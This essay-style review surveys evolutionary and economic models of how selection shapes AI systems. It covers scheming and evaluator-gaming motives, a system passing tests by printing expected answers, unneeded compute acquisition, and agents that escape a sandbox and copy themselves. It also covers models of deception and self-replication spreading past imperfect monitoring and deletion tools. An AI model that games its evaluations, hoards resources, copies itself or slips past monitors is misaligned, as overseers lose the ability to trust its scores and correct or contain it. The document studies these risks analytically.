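| Scheming | A long-term goal that being selected would serve | A high score keeps it in use, where it can pursue the goal | It seeks lasting power when it sees a good opportunity |
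| A patchwork of narrow motives | Different things in different contexts | It tends to reserve machines on coding tasks | It depends on the patchwork, and may resemble training |

The table leaves out the motive that developers usually intend, which is doing what they ask. This motive falls short of maximum fitness whenever the reward is flawed. For example, if one of the tests contains a mistake, an agent that writes correct code loses to one that writes whatever passes.

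Selection on behavior cannot separate motives that produce the same behavior, so which of them a system ends up with depends on other influences. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of special cases, which favors fitness-seeking and scheming. Many different long-term goals would also lead to scheming, though their number means little unless it reflects how neural networks learn. On the other hand, narrow habits are faster to compute. Current models also keep many tendencies from their initial training on text, and often never discover the strategy that would earn the most reward. The selection model therefore predicts that fitness makes a motive more likely, but not that a system will end up with a maximally fit one.

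Developers also test systems before releasing them, and can credibly offer a system a high reward for harmful behavior to see whether it accepts. A system that cares only about reward should accept, but one that wants to stay influential should decline, as should a competent schemer, because both can foresee that developers would change them if they accepted. Such testing therefore removes some bad motives but may favor the ones that are hardest to find.

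Resource seeking can be a cause or a consequence of selection. Gathering resources during a coding task can cause a system to be selected, because it leads to reward. Long-term power can be a consequence, because only a system that people keep can obtain it. If the developer starts subtracting points for unneeded compute, gathering resources during tasks becomes less fit. A schemer would use less compute during evaluation, so its measured resource seeking would fall while the disposition survived. This prediction assumes that the system understands its situation well. A less capable schemer might well make a mistake and no longer be selected.

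Eric Drexler, who has long described advanced AI as a set of services, questions whether AI systems need to have lasting drives. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes his argument that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, whereas organisms are selected as whole beings that must survive. An apparently single AI system may consist of dozens of specialized models that run briefly for a task and leave no unified entity behind. On this view, intelligence is a resource for people to use and does not imply an entity that wants more resources for itself.

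If Drexler is right, schemers with long-term goals should be rare unless someone builds them. But narrower kinds of resource seeking, such as a tendency to reserve spare machines, can spread through shared parameters or code even if no entity benefits. Drexler's view is therefore much more relevant to how far the behavior will extend beyond the tasks that rewarded it than to whether it can spread.

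### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that Hendrycks's prediction follows. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's framework of *Darwinian spaces*, which places evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

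Boudry and Friederich think the dimension of selection that matters most for AI is how far intelligent agents direct it. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. In their view, the argument starts from Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, but its conclusion is plausible only for *blind selection*, in which nobody chooses which variants succeed. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is decisive for which traits selection favors. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become docile as a result. AI developers can likewise be expected to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness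 or deceit.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not undo this control, citing aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more uses than either technology and that its workings are more opaque, but they note that breeders worked for millennia without understanding heredity.

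These examples support the conclusion that competition improves safety when failures are visible and harm whoever caused them. Acquiring unneeded compute often meets that condition because someone has to pay for it, but gaming an evaluator often does not, because a successful trick looks like a good score. The airline analogy is therefore more reassuring about resource seeking than about gaming.

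A selfish system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian version would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, with no effective response from the designers. Their charge of circularity is sound against an account of how selfishness begins but weaker against an account of how it spreads, because selection always starts from existing differences, which could come from training data, chance or a designer's mistake.

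Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. But they argue that escaping human control would not by itself make selection blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. They may be right, but such planning would not necessarily help people, since the systems could deliberately design their successors to seek resources.

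### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in a PNAS paper on *evolvable AI*, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a *breeder* scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments with digital organisms suggest that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

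The distinction closely matches the one between domestication and going feral. The disagreement is about how safe the breeder scenario is. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that people have bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make them better at deceiving people and evading control.

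Boudry replies that ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and programs that far surpass any grandmaster are no harder to control than their predecessors. The example shows that performance can improve without loss of control. But a chess program cannot acquire more hardware by making a move, and it usually plays under a time limit. This is close to having a fixed budget, where the correlation should vanish anyway. A coding agent with internet access and a cloud account is a harder test of Boudry's claim.

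Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. A company may select for docility, but later users may select for grabbing attention, attacking other systems or evading filters. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, who wanted different traits, produced today's crops and breeds without a central plan. When a criminal selects an AI system for attacking computers, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette.

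That reply distinguishes human selection from blind selection, but it does not establish which traits will spread. Varied preferences protect against resource seeking only if people differ in whether they favor it. If spammers, traders and programmers all favor systems that obtain more compute, their other differences will not prevent that trait from spreading among the systems they use.

The two sides also draw different conclusions about attempts at control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares these attempts to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all of them. If 10 of 1,000 unauthorized copies of a program can evade a deletion tool that removes 95% of the others, about 50 of the others survive, and the share of evaders rises from 1% to about 17%. A second use raises it to about 80% if no copies reproduce in the meantime. Boudry accepts the mechanism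 and expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral by accident or through malice. But he anticipates an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) presented his view to a wider audience in May, and a condensed version appeared as a commentary in PNAS.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered in July that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Evaluators can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behavior ("phenotypic" evaluation), so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The reply also describes a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions by exploiting security flaws. The reply concedes that evolution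 did not produce this ability, but argues that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of society, the reply calls for regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

Boudry responds that breeders until recently had only phenotypes to work with, and that excessive precaution also does harm, as with opposition to nuclear energy. He also distinguishes two meanings of "goal": the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include self-preservation, and the narrow targets that people set for AI systems. Without input, he argues, these systems wait. In his view they only appear to deceive, since deceiving anyone does not affect whether they are copied in the future.

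The last claim is too strong for systems that developers retain by score. When candidate C passed tests by printing the expected answers, its successors did depend on the evaluator's mistake, even though C needed no concept of itself. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay made a similar point about an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader argued that such behavior requires competence at a given task but no malice or ego. The incident shows that a system can leave its assigned environment while still domesticated in Boudry's sense, though it does not show a breeding population.

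Deciding when a system has moved from one scenario toward the other requires a way to measure the difference. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties: the ability to create new instances, the persistence of inherited material such as memories or code, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to the outside environment. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is. A scale like this suits the dispute better than two labels, because a company can control which models it releases while having little control over the copies its agents start.

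### The premise in dispute

Hendrycks, Boudry and the PNAS paper all predict that uncontrolled reproduction will favor dangerous traits. They also agree that human choices affect what spreads before that point. They disagree about whether people who select AI systems for useful performance will also unintentionally select for traits that weaken human control. For resource seeking, the question is whether the trait's covariance with fitness is positive or negative while humans still decide which systems to keep.

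| Position | Selection term for resource seeking | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Positive, because competition rewards systems that obtain more | Human corrections shrink as AI systems take over design |
| Cowen | Unknown until a model includes users' preferences and contracts | No specific claim |
| Instrumental convergence | Positive if score decides retention and resources raise the score | Positive if capable systems adopt resource seeking without selection |
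| Behavioral selection model | The same for all motives that produce the same behavior and fitness | Training determines which motive successors have |
| Drexler | No general pressure for whole systems to survive | Lasting drives are a design choice |
| Boudry and Friederich | Zero or negative under domestication, positive under blind selection | Designers can correct unwanted traits |
| Müller and colleagues | Positive even under breeding, if useful ability reduces control | Directed redesign can change traits much faster than mutation |

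Some of these positions are compatible. Boudry and Friederich could be right that developers remove resource seeking whenever they see it, while Müller and colleagues are right that selection for ability keeps bringing it back. Domestication would then work only as long as the designers kept making corrections, and Hendrycks predicts that competition will lead them to stop.

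## Mathematical models of long-run competition between lineages

The Price equation describes a single round of selection, but the dispute over breeding and blind selection is about what happens after many rounds. Two models from 2026 follow competing lineages over an unlimited number of generations. Harris works out where such a population ends up, and Lo and Zhao work out how fast it gets there. Neither model includes the users' preferences and contracts that Cowen asked for. The models can only show whether repeated selection for high fitness also spreads traits that nobody wanted.

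### A tree of possible programs

In Harris's infinite tree of designs, the population begins as a single program at the root. Each program has a *design kernel*, the probabilities with which it proposes each possible successor. People set a program's fitness but do not control its kernel. In each generation, the model multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness and divides the result among its successors according to the kernel. For example, ten units of a program with a fitness of 1.2 become twelve units of successors. If the program proposes one design with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25, nine of those units are the first design and three are the second.

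The kernel leaves out failed attempts, which Harris instead counts against a program's fitness. A program that often crashes has a lower fitness, and one that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero. But unless people test successors before they allocate compute, a program's fitness may not reflect how good its successors are.

Biologists already know that the fittest type does not always win. One example that Harris gives is "survival of the flattest". Organisms on a tall, narrow peak of fitness lose many of their offspring to the low ground around it, because almost any mutation does harm. Organisms on a lower but broader hill mostly mutate into others that are nearly as good. For a bell-shaped peak in two dimensions, the long-run growth factor is the height of the peak multiplied by

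2/(2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)),

where *ν* is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. A peak with a height of 2 and *ν* = 1 has a growth factor of 0.76. A hill with a height of 1.2 and *ν* = 0.01 has a growth factor of 1.09, so the hill wins. An AI system that scores brilliantly but designs fragile successors is in a similar position to an organism on the narrow peak.

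### The lineage exponent

In each generation, a lineage grows by a factor equal to the mean fitness of its current members. Over *t* generations, it therefore grows by the product of *t* means, and the *t*-th root of that product is its average growth factor per generation. The *lineage exponent* is the value this average approaches as *t* increases.

The definition uses an arithmetic mean across relatives alive at the same time, but a geometric mean across generations. Suppose every member of a lineage has a fitness of 2 in odd generations and 0.5 in even ones. The lineage returns to its original size every two generations, so its exponent is 1. If instead half the members have a fitness of 2 and half have 0.5 in every generation, the mean fitness is 1.25 each generation, so the exponent is also 1.25.

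Suppose two lineages, X and Y, start at the same size. X has a mean fitness of 1.5 in the first generation and 1.1 in every later one. Y has a mean fitness of 1.0 in the first generation and 1.2 in every later one.

| Generation | Size of X | Size of Y | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.07 | 49% |
| 6 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 51% |
| 20 | 9.17 | 31.9 | 78% |
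| 50 | 160 | 7,584 | 98% |

Lineage X's good start multiplies its size by a constant. In later generations, X grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation and Y by a factor of 1.2, so the ratio of Y to X rises by about 9% each generation, and Y overtakes X in generation 6. The first generation has no effect on these long-run growth factors.

Y wins only if the developer keeps funding it while it is behind. If the developer kept only the larger lineage after each generation, Y would be dropped after the first generation. The fitness values in the model already include the effects of such decisions, so the same two designs can have different exponents under different retention rules.

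Biologists saw a similar reversal in bacteria when they revived a frozen population of *E. coli*. Two clones whose descendants would later take over were less fit than two clones that would die out, probably because the eventual winners had more potential for further adaptation. Such reversals may be limited, however. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports competitions among more than 300 yeast strains in several growth media, some lasting about 720 generations. Every strain that made up at least 1% of a population at the end had ranked in the top 5% for initial fitness in that medium. Among those leading strains, the winner sometimes differed between repetitions of the same experiment.

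Early fitness was a good predictor of long-run success in yeast, whose offspring closely resemble their parents. It may be a worse predictor for AI systems, which can design successors that differ much more from themselves.

### Why the exponent cannot rise, and when a trait takes over

A program's lineage exponent is never lower than that of any of its descendants. Suppose one unit of program P produces *c* units of program Q after *k* generations. P's lineage includes everything that grows from those *c* units, so after *t* + *k* generations it is at least *c* times as large as Q's lineage after *t* generations. Neither the factor *c* nor the delay *k* affects the long-run growth rate, so P's exponent is at least as high as Q's.

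The exponent often falls from parent to successor, because most successors are not on the best branch. Harris calls the result winnowing. If every program has a well-defined exponent, a branch with a lower exponent than the root may produce many descendants for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to zero.

The constant *c* can be tiny. If a program has a one-in-a-million chance of designing a successor whose lineage grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation, the program's exponent is at least 1.3. That branch would catch up with a rival lineage growing by 1.1 after about 83 generations. The model is unrealistic here because it treats the population as a continuous quantity in which every possible design appears in some small amount. A developer who runs a thousand programs will almost certainly not see such a design in a given round.

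Exponents also show when a trait takes over. Divide all programs into those with the trait and those without it, and suppose that the group with the trait has the higher exponent. Its share of the population then approaches 100%. To prove this, Harris picks two numbers between the exponents, *a* and a larger number *b*. Eventually the group without the trait is smaller than *a*ᵗ and the group with it is larger than *b*ᵗ. The share without the trait is then less than

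1/(1 + (*b*/*a*)ᵗ),

which shrinks to zero.

If the exponents are equal, one trait may still die out. For example, a lineage with a constant fitness of 1 and a lineage with a fitness of *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t* both have an exponent of 1, but the size of the second is 1/*t*, so its share approaches zero.

Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth never settles on one value. This happens if a lineage alternates between a fitness of 1 and a fitness of 2, and each stretch is far longer than all the earlier ones combined. For these lineages, Harris uses the highest and lowest values to which the average keeps returning. A trait is sure to take over if the lowest value for programs with it exceeds the highest value for programs without it.

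Under the criterion, scoring well in one round is not enough for resource seeking to persist. If systems that take extra compute score well now but design successors that developers stop funding, the trait will disappear.

### Locked copies and the highest reachable fitness

Fitness can decline in this model, as the earlier case of a chain of single successors showed. Harris therefore looks for extra conditions that would prevent this decline.

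Under *η-preservation*, every program has at least a probability *η* of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. Programs can meet this condition by proposing themselves with at least that probability. Let *H* be the highest fitness that reachable programs attain or approach. The running geometric average of mean fitness then cannot stay below *ηH* in the long run. With *η* = 0.1 and *H* = 2, this bound is only 0.2. Mean fitness can also keep oscillating, because the condition does not restrict the other successors, which may be good in one generation and bad in the next.

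Under *η-locking*, every program has probability at least *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. A developer could approximate this by spending a tenth of each program's design budget on running the program unchanged, and by continuing to fund those copies according to their fitness. A developer who retires every old version when a new one arrives does not meet the condition.

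Harris proves that if locking holds and *H* is finite, almost the whole population ends up with a fitness close to *H*. Take *η* = 0.1 and *H* = 2 again, and choose a threshold a little below 2, such as 1.9. (The threshold must be above (1 − *η*)*H*, which is 1.8.) Call the locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 the elite, and all other programs the remainder. Each unit of a program in the remainder adds at most 1.9 units to the remainder of the next generation:

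- If its fitness is 1.9 or less, it has at most 1.9 units of successors in total.
- If its fitness is above 1.9, it is unlocked and has at most 2 units of successors. At least a tenth of these are locked copies that join the elite, so at most 1.8 units stay in the remainder.

The remainder therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Since reachable programs attain or approach a fitness of 2, the tree contains at least one with a fitness above 1.9, and its locked copies grow faster than the remainder from then on. Every successor of an elite member is also in the elite. By the takeover criterion, the elite's share approaches 100%. The same argument works for any threshold below 2.

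Designers of genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating mutation and selection, face a similar problem. Rudolph, in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, proved that the standard algorithm never settles on the best solution, because it loses and rediscovers that solution infinitely often. A version that stores the best solution found so far does converge. Rudolph's stored solution does not reproduce, whereas Harris's locked copies reproduce until they fill the population, and programs that still design anything new shrink to a negligible share.

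### What fails when fitness has no ceiling

If reachable fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so fit that its successors outnumber all the locked copies accumulated before it, though most of those successors may have zero fitness. In Harris's example, a fraction *η* of a record-breaking program's successors are locked copies, a fraction *ε* are an even fitter program, and the rest have zero fitness. If both fractions are 0.1 and each record exceeds the last by a large enough factor, almost 80% of the programs in every generation have zero fitness, even though mean fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that mean fitness will reach arbitrarily high values under locking, but does not know whether it can also keep falling back to low ones.

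A score with a top value, such as the number of tests passed out of 100, provides the necessary ceiling if the developer allots compute in proportion to it and never replaces the test. A limited supply of compute does not provide one, because population shares depend only on the ratios between allotments. A developer with a fixed pool could still give each new record holder a thousand times as much compute as the previous one.

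A program can also have high fitness without being useful to people. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness is a continuous function of its fitness and is bounded above and below, then average usefulness converges to the expected usefulness at the highest reachable fitness. That value may be low if the retention rule rewards something other than usefulness. The result fails if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, because a few programs can remain far below the maximum fitness even when most of the population is close to it.

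### When fitness includes deception

Harris next considers evaluators who can be mistaken. Each program has a level of capability and a strategy for gaming its evaluators by deceiving or manipulating them, and its fitness is the sum of what the two contribute. Each of these traits in a successor depends only on the same trait in its parent.

Suppose the best reachable capability contributes 1.0 to fitness and the best reachable deception contributes 0.3. Because programs inherit the two independently, some lineage can combine them, so the highest reachable fitness is 1.3. Under locking, mean fitness approaches 1.3. Neither trait's average contribution can exceed its maximum, so both must approach their maxima. When mean fitness reaches 1.29, for example, deception must contribute at least 0.29 on average, because capability contributes at most 1.0.

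The theorem gives no timescale for this. If honest programs have a fitness of 1.0 and equally capable deceptive ones have 1.05, the deceptive programs need about 188 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. At a fitness of 1.3, they need about 35. Harris expects less selection for deceiving people where automated tests replace human judgment, although programs could still game the tests.

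The result would also hold if fitness were capability multiplied by a factor for deception instead of the sum of the two contributions, since the best combination would still have the most of each. But it assumes that deception always raises fitness. Suppose that evaluators catch a fraction *q* of deceptive programs and give them a fitness of zero. A fully capable deceiver then has an expected fitness of 1.3 × (1 − *q*), which is below an honest program's 1.0 if *q* exceeds 23%. Evaluators would have to reach that rate for every equally beneficial strategy that programs can find. A strategy that they catch only 10% of the time would have an expected fitness of 1.17 and would still take over.

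The assumption that capability and deception are inherited independently matters more. If deception uses effort that would otherwise improve capability, no program can have the maximum of both. Suppose that full deception adds 0.3 to fitness but lowers capability by 0.5. An honest program then has a fitness of 1.0 and a fully deceptive one has 0.8, so deception disappears and the trade-off protects people. But if more capable programs are better deceivers, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear, high capability and high deception can still occur together, and the result still holds.

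The model's main weakness is that a program's fitness does not depend on what other programs do. Programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to human behavior, and two lineages cannot merge their code. In practice, people might become more suspicious as deception spreads, which would reduce its advantage. Suppose the advantage is 0.3 when deceivers are rare and falls by 0.05 for each 10% of the population that is deceptive. It would reach zero at 60%, and the population would settle there. Merging code would instead help deception spread, because a capable lineage could copy a deceptive strategy without developing it.

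There is some evidence that such interactions matter in biology. Khristich and colleagues suspected that a few yeast strains became more or less fit as their own numbers changed, although chance mutations could also explain the different outcomes. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's model, human responses do affect how AI systems reproduce.

### Extending the result to resource seeking

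Harris does not apply this theorem to resource seeking, but the algebra would be the same if the contribution of deception were replaced with the contribution of taking more resources than the task needs. The contribution of resource seeking will approach its maximum if it adds to the contribution of capability, programs inherit the two independently, and locking and a fitness ceiling hold.

Resource seeking itself may still settle below its maximum. Suppose that a program that claims a fraction *r* of the compute pool beyond its needs gains *r*(1 − *r*) in fitness, because larger claims interfere more with its work. The gain is greatest at *r* = 0.5, so the population would converge on programs that claim half the pool.

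The theorem can also imply selection against resource seeking. If each extra tenth of the pool raises fitness by 0.05 through better scores, but the developer deducts 0.08 for it, the highest reachable contribution to fitness is zero, which programs achieve by taking nothing extra. The population then converges on those programs. If the retention rule makes extra resources neither helpful nor harmful, every level of resource seeking is equally fit, and the theorem does not imply that any level will prevail. The extension therefore cannot settle whether selection favors resource seeking, because it assumes the sign of resource seeking's contribution to fitness.

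Two other assumptions are harder to defend for resources than for deception. The first is that a program's fitness does not depend on the rest of the population. Programs compete for a limited pool of computing time, although two of them can deceive the same evaluator without getting in each other's way. If every tenth of the pool added the same amount to fitness, the model would end with every program trying to claim the whole pool. The return on a claim would have to fall long before that, so fitness would depend on what other programs did. The second assumption is that people make all allocation decisions. A system that took compute and spent it on its own successors would partly determine its own fitness.

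### How fast a population adapts

Lo and Zhao study speed with the simpler model described earlier, in which a lineage has growth regret when its probability *f* of choosing an action differs from the probability *p* that the environment rewards that action. Everyone in a generation faces the same environment, so if a lineage always chooses the same action, bad luck hits all its members at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* gives a reason to expect such shared bad luck among AI systems: copies in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all.

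Growth regret turns out to be exactly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and gamblers who bet according to the wrong odds lose growth in a closely related way. Near the optimum, regret is approximately

(*f* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)),

so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

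To compare the three forms of evolution, Lo and Zhao change *p* suddenly from 0.4 to 0.6. At that moment, 99.99% of the population still has *f* = 0.4, and 0.01% already has *f* = 0.6. The large lineage never learns under Darwinian evolution. Under Lamarckian evolution, it closes 10% of its remaining gap to 0.6 each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, each variant first closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and the best one then learns at the same rate. The table gives the average number of generations in 200,000 simulations.

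| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Its growth advantage is only about 8% per generation, so if it were ten times rarer at the start, adaptation would take about 28 generations longer. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution would never succeed if there were no adapted individuals at the start. With learning, adaptation does not depend on rare individuals, because the large lineage can improve itself.

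Slow learning can be worse than none. If the large lineage closes only 1% of its gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution needs 223 generations to cut regret to 1%, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. Learning makes the large lineage slightly fitter, so the adapted lineage takes longer to replace it, and the gain in fitness is too small to make up for the delay. With these numbers, Lamarckian evolution has the faster long-run rate only if learning closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

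Extra variants help less and less because no variant can close more than half of the gap. Reaching 1% of the initial regret takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. An agent that has to use its own resources to search may therefore limit its search. If each variant uses 5% as many resources as a generation of learning, five variants minimize total resource use in this example. When a variant can close at most a fifth of the gap, that number falls to three.

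These comparisons favor agent-directed evolution because they assume that every variant moves toward the target and that the evaluator always picks the closest one. In Harris's model, by contrast, redesign can make successors worse. The speeds in the table are better evidence of how much learning and search can help than of how fast real AI systems will improve.

### Fast adaptation to the wrong target

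Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 shows that when the evaluator has the wrong target, extra search only brings a lineage to the wrong behavior sooner. Regret measured against the evaluator's target falls as fast as it would with the right target, while true regret approaches the regret of the wrong target. Rapid improvement in a score is therefore no evidence that the score measures the right thing.

Natural selection on real outcomes can still correct the population. The small lineage that already behaves correctly keeps a growth advantage equal to the true regret of the wrong target, so it eventually replaces the misled lineage.

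A smaller error in an evaluator does less harm in each generation but can persist for much longer, because the correct lineage takes longer to spread. Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 and the initial shares are the same as before. If the evaluator's target is 0.9, the large lineage's true regret approaches about 0.31, nearly four times its regret when the environment changed, and the correct lineage needs roughly 30 generations to grow to half the population. If the target is 0.65, the large lineage's true regret approaches only about 0.005, but the correct lineage needs roughly 1,700 generations.

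This correction depends on two conditions that AI development may not meet. First, some lineage must already behave correctly rather than follow the evaluator. If every developer trains against the same flawed benchmark, there may be no such lineage. Second, real outcomes must determine which systems reproduce. They did not for candidate C, which the developer kept because of its trick. They also need not in Harris's model, where fitness is whatever people choose to reward. Sales could provide some independent feedback, but only if customers can tell that a system is worse than its score suggests.

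## Economic models of AI systems that reproduce themselves

Sales can correct a flawed evaluation only to the extent that buyers can tell good systems from bad ones. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied how well buyers must distinguish them in an economy where machines build other machines. In their model, market prices can keep self-promoting machines rare if buyers know each machine's software exactly, but if buyers' information is even slightly imprecise, the only stable outcome is an economy that produces nothing for people.

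### Machines that build copies of themselves

In this economy, a machine is a unit of hardware with software installed. A single number, *h*, describes the software. The machine turns its first *h* units of output into copies of itself, with the same software, and the rest into consumer goods. People cannot edit the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine receives, so they can unplug any machine. The economy has one unit of electricity in total.

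Machines last for one generation, so the stock stays constant if each machine makes one copy. Suppose that a machine with *e* units of electricity produces

*f*(*e*) = 3*e*/(1 + *e*)

units of output. If *H* machines share the electricity equally, they produce 3*H*/(1 + *H*) units in total. Replacing the machines takes *H* of these, which leaves 3*H*/(1 + *H*) − *H* for consumers. Consumption is highest, at about 0.54, with a stock of about 0.73 machines. Each machine then produces 1.73 units, of which one is a copy and 0.73 are consumer goods. With a stock of 2, each machine produces only one unit, and replacing the machines uses up all the output.

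This function is simpler than the paper requires. Ely and Szentes assume that the marginal product of hardware or electricity grows without limit as the amount used approaches zero, whereas here it is at most three units of output per unit of input. The difference does not affect the results below.

A machine practices a form of resource seeking when it uses output to make more copies than the one needed to replace it. This automatically raises the machine's fitness, because the extra copies are its own successors. The model therefore assumes that resource seeking is advantageous, and is used to test whether prices can remove that advantage.

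A *market equilibrium* is a set of prices at which every firm makes its most profitable choice, supply equals demand in every market, and firms earn zero profit because new firms are free to enter. An equilibrium is *evolutionarily stable* if machines with altered software, when too few to affect prices, cannot outgrow the standard ones.

### Transparent and opaque software

When software is transparent, each type of machine can have its own price. In the efficient economy, a standard machine costs 1 and the electricity to run it costs 0.73. A mutant with *h* = 1.1 makes 1.1 copies and 0.63 units of consumer goods. If buyers also pay 1 for each of its copies, its owner breaks even, as the owner of a standard machine does, and has no reason to unplug it. The mutants then spread even though everyone can identify them. If mutants sell for nothing, running one brings in 0.63 and costs 0.73, so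 the owner leaves it off.

Ely and Szentes prove that some equilibrium prices of this second kind keep the efficient economy stable. But transparency alone does not guarantee those prices, because equilibrium allows many different prices for machines that nobody sells yet.

When software is opaque, all machines sell for the same price and receive the same electricity. The mutant makes 1.1 copies per generation while a standard machine makes one, so its lineage grows about 117-fold in 50 generations. The efficient equilibrium is therefore unstable. The machines-only equilibrium is stable because no machine has enough electricity to make more than one copy, whatever its software.

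Ely and Szentes prove which equilibria resist invasion, but do not trace how an economy would move from one to the other. The example suggests a gradual decline. Suppose that owners can scrap surplus machines for free and that people run the number of machines that maximizes consumption. Ely and Szentes expect that free scrapping would not change their analysis qualitatively. If every machine has software *h*, consumption is then (√3 − √*h*)².

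| Copies each machine makes (*h*) | Human consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 |

Each type can invade the one above it because it makes more copies with the same amount of electricity. But by the second row, consumption has already fallen by 13%, which people would probably notice.

### Noisy monitoring

Ely and Szentes consider the intermediate case the most relevant in practice. Before buying a machine, a buyer sees a signal equal to the number of copies the machine's parent made, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. Standard machines make one copy, so their signals fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. In an equilibrium where all machines are standard, buyers have no reason to pay less for a machine with any signal in this range. They can identify a mutant only if its signal is above 1 + *a*.

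Suppose that buyers destroy every copy with such a signal, which is the worst case for the mutant. A mutant that makes *h* copies then leaves an average of

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*. The paper's Equation 9 gives the effect of a small increase in *h*:

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *g* is the probability density of the error. The first part is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. Near *h* = 1, the gain is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero, because a small mutant exposes itself only when the error is almost as large as possible.

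Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, most likely near zero, and steadily less likely toward the extremes.

| Copies the mutant makes | Chance of exposure | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |
| 1.10 | 50% | −45% |

Doubling the number of extra copies quadruples the chance of exposure, so halving the number reduces the risk by more than the benefit. A mutant that makes few enough extra copies therefore always has a net gain. Theorem 3 follows: the efficient equilibrium is unstable if the signals are even slightly imperfect. Only the equilibrium with zero human consumption is stable.

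Greater precision does slow the growth, though. With errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-growing mutant would need about 965 generations to multiply 117-fold, compared with 50 when software is opaque. With errors of up to 0.01, it would need about 95,000. People would have a long time to improve the monitoring or replace the software.

The theorem also depends on very large errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, mutants making 1.01 copies would expose themselves 5% of the time. Their numbers would then shrink by 4% per generation, so the efficient economy would be stable.

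### Testing the other assumptions

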